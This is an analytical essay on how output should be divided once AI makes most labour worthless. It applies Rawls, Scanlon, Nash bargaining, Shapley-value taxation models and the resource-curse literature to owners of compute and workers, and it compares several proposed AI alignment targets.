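In *Justice as Fairness*, the philosopher John Rawls (1958) wrote that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He was objecting to R. B. Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide evenings of practice between two musicians. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather they both played at once than neither. Luke plays the piano and would rather neither played than both. Luke has more to fear if they fail to agree, so Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls then supposed that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and that Luke plays violin sonatas. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes.

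Once AI can do the workers' jobs, the owners of compute are in the drummer's position. They lose nothing if talks with the workers fail, so they have no reason to concede anything.

Rawls's remedy was to have people agree on principles for judging complaints before they know which complaints they will have. Since the principles will bind everyone in circumstances nobody can foresee, each person has reason to choose as if an enemy would assign them their place. Rawls thought they would start from equality and accept an inequality only if everyone gained from it. He kept this starting point in his last book. He also rejected shares based on political power, wealth or native endowments there, in a passage quoted in Otsuka (2025), *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. His difference principle permits inequalities of income only if they bring the greatest benefit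 to the least advantaged.

Suppose the owners in the thousand-person economy would install only half as much compute if everyone received the same income. Output would be 50,900, or 50.9 per person. If letting each owner keep 300 is enough to get all 10,000 units installed, the workers can have 78.8 each. Everyone gains, so Rawls would allow this inequality. He would not let owners keep more than needed to get the compute installed, because the extra would come from the workers, much less let them keep 1,000 each while workers get 1.

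But in 1958 Rawls also assumed that the parties could cooperate fruitfully and were "sufficiently equal in power and ability" that none could dominate the others. AI could make both assumptions false. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum criticized the whole social contract tradition for assumptions like these. She argued that it treats two separate questions as one: who designs the principles of justice, and whom the principles are for. If the designers are people of similar abilities who cooperate because they benefit from it, anyone who can't contribute is considered only after the productive have settled the terms. Rawls did postpone the question of people with severe disabilities in this way.

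Nussbaum started from human dignity instead. She held that everyone is entitled to a threshold level of certain capabilities, such as being able to live a life of normal length, have good health and take part in political decisions. This directly supports the sick person's claim to 150. But she didn't try to settle how to divide what remains once everyone has reached the threshold, and in an economy that produces 100,900, the remainder could be most of the total.

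T. M. Scanlon's version of the contract doesn't require the parties to gain from one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could be reasonably rejected by someone looking for principles that everyone could accept. The agreement he imagined must be unforced, and in an earlier essay he counted people as forced if they give in because others can hold out longer.

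To apply the test, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to each principle. Suppose a worker needs 10 to live. If everyone keeps what they can make alone, a worker gets 1 and starves. If every worker gets 10 instead, an owner has 919 rather than 1,000. The owner's objection to having less is much weaker than the worker's objection to starving, and being able to leave doesn't strengthen it.

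Knowing where to stop is harder. Taking another 100 from each owner would bring the workers to about 21, and people who agree on the first transfer may well disagree on the second. An owner could also object that the compute belongs to whoever paid for it, and nobody can judge how reasonable that objection is without a prior view about property.

### Four proposals for AI

Two papers apply these ideas to AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want an AI system to follow standards that all its stakeholders have negotiated. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want AI to estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to if they could bargain with full information, and to use shortcuts such as ordinary rules when making that estimate would take too much computing.

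*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that common alignment targets, such as following human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", don't take seriously the need to justify what AI systems do. It proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. The oldest of the four proposals is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would have AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. His later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains in more detail whose wishes it should include.

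| Proposal | Who counts | With what weight | Where the agreement starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Everyone with a stake in a particular AI system | No set weights, but each person is owed a justification | A fair position, which they don't specify |
| Levine and colleagues | Everyone a decision affects | Everyone's gain enters the formula in the same way | What each person would get without an agreement |
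| Gabriel and Keeling | Everyone an AI system affects | No set weights, but each person has a claim to fair treatment | A fair process |
| Yudkowsky | Every living person | Equal | An equal say for everyone, whatever they own |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two accounts of a fair agreement. Under the first, an agreement is fair if everyone does better than in an originally fair bargaining position. Under the second, which follows Scanlon, developers must justify a standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward the second, which could give copyright holders a veto over an AI that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

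Their answer to failed negotiations is less helpful to people without bargaining power. If an AI system does little harm to outsiders, they see no great loss in each party running its own system when the parties can't agree, because the parties give up only the gain from cooperating. In the additive economy that gain is zero, so by this reasoning the owners could run their own AI and leave each worker with 1, unless the workers could show that being left out was itself a harm.

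Gabriel took a position closer to Rawls's in an earlier essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He argued that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI when it becomes part of society's main institutions, and that these norms require particular attention to the worst-off. By that standard, the workers' low income is a reason to change the target even if nobody has harmed them.

### What Nash's rule gives people with nothing to offer

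Levine and colleagues define a contract as an agreement that self-interested people join freely because each expects to do better under it than under their best outside option. They suggest measuring how good an arrangement is by the product of everyone's gains, as in Nash's bargaining theory. They value the contractualist approach partly because it stops one party from imposing its views on the rest.

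In the economy after AI, what people can make alone already adds up to the whole output. If anyone received more than they could make alone, someone else would receive less than they could make alone and refuse to join. Nash's rule therefore gives each worker 1 and each owner 1,000, as the core does. Any other bargaining rule that leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement gives the same result, however much weight it puts on the workers.

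The two standards differ again when cooperation produces gains to share. Suppose cooperation between people and AI adds 3,000 to output. If all thousand people bargain as individuals and value money equally, Nash's rule gives each of them 3 more than they could make alone, so a worker gets 4 and an owner gets 1,003. In the core, a worker gets only about 2.67. The owners would block the Nash division by leaving with half the workers, because that group could make about 102,570 on its own but would receive only 102,100 under Nash's rule. So Nash's rule can give workers more than the core does, but the extra can come only from the gains from cooperation.

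Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can estimate such agreements. In one case, an AI has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when the collaborator can't be reached. In the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects. Models told to follow rules often got these cases wrong, while models told to simulate a bargain got nearly all of them right but generated much more text. This is encouraging for everyday decisions in which everyone has something to gain, but it is little evidence of how a simulated bargain would treat a person with nothing to offer.

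The result for the workers changes completely if the bargain starts somewhere else:

| Where the bargain starts | Left to share | Worker gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person could make alone | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| An equal share of the compute, plus one's own labor | 0 | 101 | 100 |
| Nothing for anyone | 100,900 | 100.9 | 100.9 |

Nash's rule is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the starting point. Starting from a free-for-all, as Vanderschraaf does, would leave something to divide, but the workers' share would depend on how much damage they could do. Rawls rejected that principle. People who want the bargain to protect workers regardless of their power therefore have to choose the starting point on moral grounds, so they can't claim, as defenders of the core do, to have avoided moral disagreement.

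Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would still work if stability were replaced with a different goal, such as Scanlon's test. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centered on impartial deliberation. If the people deliberating had to set aside what each could get alone, the additive economy would no longer determine the answer.

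### Equal weight for every living person

Yudkowsky's fixed starting point is equal weight for every living person. A few people with strong wishes may still outweigh many with weak ones, so this isn't necessarily majority rule. It also doesn't guarantee equal incomes, because people might want something else on reflection.

His moral reason is that people who build a superintelligence for everyone shouldn't be jerks to everybody else by acting only on their own wishes or their friends'. His strategic reason is that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without much negotiation. If builders and politicians can agree on it early, they have less reason to fight over whose values the AI will serve.

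On Arbital, the strategic reason also helps explain why the project leaves out animals and the dead. They don't sponsor it, and they won't withdraw political support if it ignores them. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

Like workers whom nobody needs, small children and tribes who have never heard of AI can't withdraw support, yet Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems more jerkish than ignoring the dead, and that the living will live in the future the AI shapes. He adds that their relatives might take offense and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons would apply equally to the workers. Their relatives' offense would help them only if the relatives had some power.

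Other people have doubted that strategy leads to equal weights at all. In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, an essay proposing that AI should be good for all sentient beings, one reader argued that membership in the group whose wishes count is "a question of power, and associated need to coordinate, not caring". Another replied that a real bargain would greatly overrepresent heads of state and the employees of AI companies. A reader of the Arbital page suggested an alternative very close to the core. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the reader argued, the obvious approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect, whereas equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

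One participant in the *Moral Alignment* discussion defended equal weights, arguing that people find it harder to coordinate on complicated formulas and may race to build the AI instead. This seems right if many groups could join such a race. But if only a few could, they would need a simple rule only among themselves, such as "every company with a data center gets a share." Including everyone else would then need a separate moral justification.

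Yudkowsky's proposal also has a safeguard that treats people unequally. The AI would work out what the project's contributors want, weighted by how much they contributed, and give them a single vote for or against the result for all of humanity. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that version too, the AI would shut down safely, and people would rethink the plan or turn to a fallback agreed in advance. The contributors couldn't amend either version, and the AI would disregard any hope they had of a better deal after a rejection, so they could use the veto to block a future they found too horrible to allow, but not to hold out for a larger share.

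Even an equal starting point can give some people far too much power. Yudkowsky suggested combining people's wishes using philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which representatives of different views negotiate. In the original version, the negotiation starts from a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of becoming dictator. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note crediting Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to them. They would do better to let the 1 percent use all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. A fair starting point therefore has to limit what people may do to one another as well as give them equal influence.

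### Whether anyone would build it

The main objection to fair claims as a standard is that the people who build AI may have no reason to adopt it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that building AI to serve the combined preferences of all humanity would go against the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of success, since even developers with a public mission have to raise capital and obey the laws of their home countries.

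They expect negotiated standards to do better, because largely self-interested parties can gain from them. But in the additive economy, the owners gain nothing by negotiating with the workers, and an equal division would leave each owner about 899 worse off. So if the starting point is fair enough to help the workers, the objection to impartial AI also applies to their own proposal.

Defenders of fair claims can reply that this objection is about what people can achieve, not what is right. Slaveholders often had no self-interested reason to accept abolition, but their refusal didn't justify slavery. The reply seems logically correct to me, but a standard for AI is also meant to guide the people who choose a target, and they need to know what to do if the owners will reject the fairest target.

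People also don't act only from self-interest. Scanlon thought we have reason to want to be able to justify our conduct to others, and Yudkowsky addresses his argument to builders who would rather not be jerks. If enough developers, voters and officials have such motives, a fair target could win more support than we would expect from the owners' incomes alone.

### Fairness within the limits of stability

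A middle view uses stability to determine which targets are feasible and fairness to choose among them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest something similar when they treat incentives and political feasibility as constraints on a target and look elsewhere for its positive aims.

How much this helps depends on how many stable divisions there are. With one owner and one worker who make 100 together and nothing apart, every split is stable, so a designer can choose 50 each or any other split considered fair. With 100 owners and 100 workers, competition narrows each worker's pay to between 49.9 and 50.1. In the additive economy only one division is stable, so a designer who accepts the middle view must give each worker 1.

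Fairer divisions can be stable if leaving is costly. If breaking away would cost each owner 81, any pay between 1 and 10 per worker is stable. The core does not rank these amounts, but a designer who gives priority to the worst-off would choose 10. If breaking away would cost each owner about 899, even an equal division would be stable.

The middle view could mislead people into treating the limit as a fact of nature. A shortage of compute limits what workers can have no matter what anyone wants, but the limit of 1 exists because the owners would leave if workers got more. The philosopher G. A. Cohen compared such arguments to a kidnapper's. A kidnapper can truthfully tell parents that they will get their child back only if they pay, and perhaps they should pay, but he can't justify his conduct that way. Owners who call a fairer target infeasible are likewise predicting their own choice.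 A designer may have to plan around that choice, but doesn't have to accept that the result is fair, and has a reason to support changes that would make a fairer target feasible.

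## What votes and threats add to a group's bargaining position

So far, a coalition's worth has included only what its members can produce. But workers outnumber owners nine to one in the thousand-person economy, and in a democracy they can vote to tax the owners even if they produce almost nothing. People without a vote may be able to strike, riot or sabotage a data center. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2010), in *A model of equilibrium institutions*, assume that people in power set the rules to suit themselves and that the threat of rebellion restrains them. If a coalition's worth includes such powers, workers may have a much stronger bargaining position than their labor alone would give them.

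### A compromise between seizing and destroying

*Power and Taxes* (Aumann and Kurz, 1977) models the taxes people would agree on if their bargaining positions depended on votes as well as wealth. In the model, any majority can take everything the minority owns. The minority can't prevent this, but it can destroy its property first so that the majority gains nothing. Workers can do the same with their labor by going on strike.

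Nobody carries out these threats in the model, but they determine the terms of a compromise.

1. For every way of splitting the population into two sides, each side announces what it will do if they fail to agree. It picks the threat that maximizes its own payoff minus the other side's, because hurting the other side improves its bargaining position as much as helping itself.
2. The worth of each side is what it would have if both carried out their threats.
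3. The Shapley value of the resulting game determines what each person gets.

Suppose the 900 workers face the 100 owners. The workers threaten to seize the compute, and the owners threaten to destroy it. Carrying out these threats would leave the workers with the 900 they produce and the owners with nothing. If the two sides split the remaining 100,000 evenly, the workers get 50,900 and the owners 50,000. The Shapley value also depends on every other way of dividing the population, including those that put owners and workers on the same side.

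With transferable payoffs, each person gets half of their own endowment plus half of the average endowment. An endowment is what a person can make alone, which is 1 for a worker and 1,000 for an owner. We can derive the rule by imagining people joining a group one at a time in random order.

1. While the group is a minority, its worth is zero, so people who join at this stage add nothing.
2. Once the group is a majority, each new member adds their own endowment. Everyone has about an even chance of joining this late, so on average they add half their endowment.
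3. One person turns the minority into a majority. The group's worth then jumps from zero to what its members own, which averages about half the total, or 50,450. Each of the thousand people is equally likely to be that person, so this adds 50.45 to everyone's average.

A worker therefore gets 0.50 + 50.45 = 50.95, and an owner gets 500 + 50.45 = 550.45. These figures are for a very large population. With exactly a thousand people, the handling of ties changes them by about 0.1 percent.

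The compromise is the same as a 50 percent tax on everyone, with the revenue shared equally. In Kurz and Aumann's model the marginal rate is never below 50 percent, and it is higher if people dread losing everything. If everyone values income by its square root, for example, the rate is two-thirds, which gives a worker 67.6 and an owner 400.6.

This result depends less on majority rule than it appears to. Osborne (1979), in *An Analysis of Power in Exchange Economies*, found that the compromise is the same if a group's power grows in proportion to its size. But he also pointed out that some small groups, such as workers in essential industries, are very powerful because they can unionize and refuse to cooperate with anyone else. The Shapley value leaves this out, so it could understate the power of a few hundred technicians who keep the data centers running.

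### Why land bears a higher tax than labor

Landowners can't destroy their land to keep it from a majority. *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?* (Osborne 1984) changes the model so that a minority can withhold its labor, but a majority can always take the land and farm it. Landowners then have no useful threat, and the compromise taxes land more heavily than labor. If a bare majority is enough to impose taxes, the marginal tax rate on land is 100 percent, so owning land makes no difference to what a person ends up with.

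Economists have long had another reason to tax land heavily: a tax cannot reduce the amount of land. Osborne derived the same pattern from who has power, without assuming that anyone wants an efficient tax.

If compute is like land, the person who completes a majority brings the group control of all the compute, which produces 100,000, plus about 450 from its members' labor. Averaged over a thousand people, that is 100.45 each. Later members add only their own labor, which is worth another 0.50 on average to a worker and nothing to an owner. So a worker gets 100.95 and an owner 100.45, almost the same as under an equal right of withdrawal, even though nobody has assumed that people have an equal claim to the compute.

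Osborne's 1979 study also considered a weaker majority, which can tax only what people trade. In the simplest cases, the compromise then takes half of what each person gains from trade. The same method gives figures for the economy before AI:

| What a majority can take from the others | Worker before AI | Owner before AI | Worker after AI | Owner after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.67 | 15 | 1 | 1,000 |
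| Only what they trade | 2.33 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Everything, unless they destroy it first | 2.33 | 9 | 50.95 | 550.45 |
| Machines or compute in working order, but not labor | 3.10 | 2.12 | 100.95 | 100.45 |

The second row is bad news for workers. Before AI, a majority that could block trade could block all production. After AI, owners don't need to trade, so a tax on trade raises nothing from them. This is an extreme case, since real owners of compute still buy energy and sell services.

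In the last row, AI removes an advantage that labor had. Before AI, a majority that seized all the machines would have more machines per worker, so each additional worker would be worth more to it. Workers would keep about 59 percent of their market pay of 1.67, plus their share of the rest. Osborne noted that the tax on labor can fall below half when land is present. After AI, extra compute doesn't make labor more productive, and the tax on labor is exactly half.

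The vote also makes up a much larger part of what workers have after AI. In the third row, labor contributes 0.83 of a worker's 2.33 before AI, but only 0.50 of the 50.95 after it.

### Whether compute is more like land or labor

Data centers are large and need a steady supply of power, so a government can find and seize them, as it can land. But their owners may be able to wipe the software, disable the chips or order the staff to leave before the police arrive. Compute would then be more like labor, which workers can withhold.

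Owners may also be able to move compute out of the majority's reach and keep using it, which neither a landowner nor a striking worker can do. If they could move all of it, a worker would get 0.95 and an owner 1,000.45. Workers would do slightly worse than with no taxes, because a majority could still tax labor and the owners vote too.

The calculation can treat each part of the compute separately. Suppose a government could seize 60 percent in working order, the owners could disable 20 percent, and the remaining 20 percent was abroad. The compromise would give a worker 70.95 and an owner 370.45. How much workers can get from their votes therefore depends partly on where companies build data centers and who else knows how to run them.

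The comparison with land is also limited, because Osborne's model takes the amount of land as given, whereas owners who expect a majority to seize their compute can stop building more.

### When wealth buys influence

These figures give everyone the same voting power. In Osborne's 1984 paper, a person's voting weight can rise with wealth, because a rich group may be able to lobby more effectively than a poor one. If payoffs are transferable and owners can destroy their compute, each person keeps half of their own endowment, and the other half of everyone's endowments is pooled and divided in proportion to voting weight.

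| How voting weight rises with income | Worker gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50.95 | 550.45 |
| With the square root of income | 12.92 | 892.73 |
| In proportion to income | 1 | 1,000 |
| With the square of income | 0.50 | 1,004.50 |

Votes redistribute nothing if influence rises in proportion to income, and if it rises faster, the poor pay taxes to subsidize the rich, as Osborne also found. Workers would then lose half of their already low pay. In the second row, an owner has 1,000 times a worker's income but only about 32 times the influence, and workers still get almost 13 times what they can make alone. So money can distort politics a great deal before workers' votes become worthless, but owners can buy more influence as incomes become more unequal.

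Raising the share of votes needed to impose taxes also protects owners. If taxes require two-thirds of the vote, the tax rate with transferable payoffs falls from a half to a third, and a worker gets 34.3. If compute is like land, the tax on it falls from 100 percent to two-thirds, and a worker gets 67.6.

Voting rights seem to matter much less for decisions that affect everyone in the same way. In *Power and Public Goods*, Aumann, Kurz and Neyman (1987) applied the same theory to goods that everybody can enjoy once somebody produces them, and found that the outcome doesn't depend on who may vote. In one example, half the people prefer television and half prefer libraries. The two groups have equal resources and mirror-image tastes, but only the television fans can vote. The theory still predicts equal amounts of television and libraries.

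When people vote on income, the person who completes a majority determines which half of the population can take from the other half. When they vote on public goods, both halves are usually a fair sample of the population and both enjoy whatever the winners produce, so winning gives neither side an advantage over the other. This no longer holds if a majority can keep other people from using the good.

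A shared AI's general rules resemble a public good, whereas a person's allotment of compute is private. On this theory, votes would do more to change how much compute workers get than to change the rules. This may not hold in practice, because Aumann and colleagues' intuitive explanation depends on people being able to sell their votes, which democracies generally forbid.

### Why majority power doesn't help through the core

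Votes help workers in these models because the models use the Shapley value. The core gives a very different result. The derivation that follows is original to this report.

Suppose first that people can destroy their wealth. A majority can then guarantee itself only what its own members have, because everyone else would destroy their own wealth. A minority can guarantee itself nothing. Leaving everyone's income as it is passes the stability test, because no majority could be sure of more.

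No other division is stable. Under any redistribution, some people gain and others lose the same total amount. Of the thousand people, the 501 with the smallest gains or largest losses must lose as a group, so they would do better by forming a majority and keeping what they have.

In the compromise that gives workers 50.95 each, the bottom 501 are the 100 owners and any 401 of the workers. Together they would receive about 75,476, but could keep 100,401 by leaving. Although workers outnumber them, the owners can therefore form a majority against the tax by paying 401 workers more than 50.95 each for their votes.

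Now suppose a majority can seize all the compute in working order. Any 501 people can then make 100,000 plus the value of their own labor. The other 499 can receive at most their marginal contribution, which is only the value of their labor. This limit applies to every group of 499 or fewer. If we split the whole population into three such groups, they can receive at most 900 in total, but there is 100,900 to divide. No division satisfies all the limits, so the core is empty.

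Even equal shares fail, because any 501 workers would receive 50,551 between them but could make 100,501 by taking the compute and excluding everyone else. The core is also empty if a majority can seize only 1 percent of the compute, since the limits still add up to less than the total. Requiring two-thirds or nine-tenths of the vote doesn't solve the problem either, because the same argument works with smaller groups.

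Majority power can therefore help the poor if a designer uses the Shapley value, but not if the designer requires core stability. It either leaves the core unchanged, where each worker gets 1, or makes every division unstable.

### Threats and the alpha-core

The alpha-core is the version of the core in which a departing group expects the worst response from everyone else. A group blocks a division only if it has a joint plan that makes every member better off whatever the outsiders do.

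Treutlein notes that this definition allows for threats, because the worst response may also hurt the outsiders. He compares the alpha-core with versions that make other assumptions about how outsiders respond and finds that it is the largest. A group that expects the worst has less reason to leave, so more divisions are stable.

This could help the workers, because owners who left would risk losing output to sabotage. If each worker could destroy 9 units of output belonging to any group that left them out, the owners would lose 8,100 units by leaving together, and a target that gave every worker 10 would be stable. A group of owners who took some workers along would avoid part of the sabotage but would have to pay those workers. If each worker could destroy 99.9 units, even an equal division would be stable. In this example, each additional unit that every worker can destroy raises the most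 a stable target can give each worker by one unit.

But owners can make threats too. If they could ruin whatever workers tried to do on their own, the amount a worker could secure by leaving would fall from 1 to 0. Unlike the ordinary core, which guarantees workers what they can produce alone, the alpha-core guarantees only what they can defend. Workers would do badly under the alpha-core if AI made the owners' property easy to guard and the workers' easy to attack.

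### The objection to rewarding threats

Rawls thought that threats were no basis for a fair division. Treutlein adds that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and that people often can't commit to carrying out a threat that would also hurt them. In one of his examples, two parties get 3 each if they act separately and could get 4 each by cooperating. The first party can also do something that would leave it with 2 and the second with −3. If bargaining starts from that threat, Nash's rule gives the first party 4.75 and the second 2.5, which is less than the second would get if they acted separately.

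Another objection is that rewarding threats gives people a reason to prepare them. In Kurz and Aumann's theory, harming the other side counts as much as helping one's own. Suppose two equal sides bargain, and one spends 1 on a weapon that could destroy 10 of the other's wealth. The first side ends up 4 better off and the second 5 worse off. A weapon is worth buying whenever it can destroy more than twice what it costs, so the second side has reason to buy one too. If it does, their positions are equal again, and each has lost the 1 it spent.

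Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two sides that can spend resources on "guns", which improve their threats but leave less to divide. When the sides are alike, both do best under the bargaining rule that gives threats the least influence of those compared. Under that rule, each side gives up the same amount from the best outcome it could hope for. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have economic benefits, even when they look like mere rhetoric.

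A better rule may not prevent arming when people have little to gain from trading with one another. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* finds that if the gains from trade are large, some rules can support peace without arming, although Nash's rule never does. If the gains are small enough, both sides arm under every rule it considers. Owners and workers gain nothing from trade in the additive economy, so a better rule would help least there.

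The Shapley value has the same weakness. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces this weakness to the step in which everyone splits into two sides and each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The essay looks for rules that depend less on threats.

However, a rule that ignored every threat would also take away some of the workers' legitimate power. A strike is a threat to withhold labor, and most people see it differently from a threat to blow up a data center. To separate the two, a designer has to decide what each side is entitled to do if they fail to agree. Treutlein similarly says that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on what we take as the default outcome. Owners would say the default is that they keep their compute, so a vote to seize it is extortion. Workers could reply that the owners' threat to destroy the compute is the extortion.

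The arms-race objection is weaker against votes than against sabotage, because when everyone has one vote, nobody can gain more votes by buying weapons, and voting doesn't destroy anything. But if money buys influence, voting can still lead to a costly contest. In the economy after AI, each owner would get about 450 more if influence were proportional to income rather than equal, so the owners together could spend up to 45,000 on lobbying before it stopped being worthwhile.

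## Whether political rights outlast economic usefulness

In the compromise that Kurz and Aumann predict, votes raise a worker's income from 1 to about 51. That prediction assumes that officials and police would carry out a majority's decision to take the compute. Governments today have practical reasons to respect voters, because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI met these needs, people in power could ignore elections or stop holding them without losing much.

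### How governments could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that elections are only the most visible thing that keeps a state responsive to its citizens. They think the state's dependence on people's work and cooperation may matter more. AI could remove that dependence in several steps:

1. AI produces a growing share of output, so governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. They have less reason to invest in people's skills.
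2. AI takes over surveillance, policing and fighting. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the groups they come from risks a mutiny. Machines would remove that risk and could also detect protests before they grow.
3. AI helps to write and interpret the law, which may become too complex for people to use without it.
4. Taking rights away now costs a government less. Meanwhile, competition with other states pushes it to hand over still more work to AI.

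None of this requires a coup. Kulveit and colleagues imagine countries where people still vote but have little effect on the main decisions.

The thousand-person economy shows how large the first step could be. Suppose the government taxes all income at 30 percent. Before AI, workers pay 450 of the 900 it collects, and if they all stopped working, it would collect nothing. After AI, they pay 270 of about 30,270, so the government would lose less than 1 percent of its revenue if they all stopped working.

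Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about companies as well as states. They argue that powerful organizations look after people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power, and that AI removes the first reason and weakens the second. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30 percent from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in those two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that governments were losing interest in their people.

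They also argue that governments would have no incentive to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. That claim seems too strong if people's work keeps some value. If schooling made every worker a fifth more productive, it would add about 286 to output before AI and 180 after, so a government would still collect some extra tax. But the gain would shrink from 9.5 percent of output to 0.2 percent. A government competing hard with its rivals might well spend the money on compute instead, though one that could afford both would still have a reason to run cheap schools.

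A government could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem from the economy to the state. The government would no longer need revenue from the people who depend on it for income. In Kurz and Aumann's compromise, about 99 percent of a worker's income after AI comes from redistribution, so workers who lost the vote could lose nearly all of their income.

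### What the critics accept

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published reply, accepts that states lose an incentive to serve citizens whose labor has no value, but disputes the claim that all of humanity could lose power. It argues that if AI systems did what their operators wanted, heads of state and of AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and would be few enough to coordinate. The essay therefore expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, which would be as bad for most workers as all of humanity losing power.

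Some of its other points are more hopeful for ordinary people. They could tax AI's income at more than 50 percent, and each person could have an AI to represent their political interests. Because the change would be gradual, people could also study the problem as it appeared and respond with AI's help. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that a corporation's AI systems can share information and pursue one strategy, while millions of personal AI systems would serve people with different aims.

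I think a gradual change helps people only if they act early. They will understand the problem better once AI has taken over more of the economy, but by then they will have less leverage to do anything about it.

Drago and Laine say that governments came to treat people better partly because of incentives, but also because moral ideas changed and societies could afford it. They expect AI to make it more affordable. In the economy after AI, giving each worker 10 would take 9 percent of output, or less than 1 percent if compute grew tenfold. Owners who cared only slightly about workers might then be willing to pay, so it matters how strongly incentives have shaped politics in the past.

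### Oil and democracy

States funded by oil are the usual comparison, because their rulers can raise money without taxing many people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that states with higher fuel exports as a share of their economy were less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income and religion, and that this was true beyond the Middle East. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of the economy, lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

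Ross tested three explanations and found some support for each. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously on supporters, so fewer people demand a say in government. They can also afford stronger security forces. An economy that grows by selling oil may not go through the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to bring democracy. The first explanation draws on the history of England and France, where people demanded representation when kings tried to raise taxes. Ross notes that the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign of this pattern in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

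In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding that relying on oil makes countries less democratic. Oil-reliant countries may differ from others in lasting, unmeasured ways that could explain why they are less democratic. So Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, promoted democracy.

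In *The Big Oil Change* (2012), Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments of developing countries captured oil income that had gone to foreign companies. This plausibly explains the change, since oil can't help a ruler stay in power if someone else gets the money. By 2013, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross considered the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

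That finding is weaker evidence about democracies that already exist. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Botswana relied more heavily on its resources, with mineral exports worth 35 percent of its economy in 1995, compared with 13 percent for Norway's fuel exports. It has held competitive elections since before its diamond boom, and the party that had governed since independence in 1966 handed over power when it lost in 2024.

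In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, Teodoro Obiang had ruled for more than a decade when large-scale oil production began. He is still in power, and his small circle controls the oil money. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare the country with Oman, another autocracy with a similar resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

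Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because it could spot threats early and defeat an uprising with drones. They also point out that a ruler who has bought off the public can go back to repression later.

Oil can make democracy easier for the rich to accept. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had on average been more democratic than their neighbors. His explanation is that a government with oil money can help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections. The same would apply to AI if the public owned the compute. If the rich owned it, they would have more to fear from elections than they do now, because taxing AI would mean taxing them.

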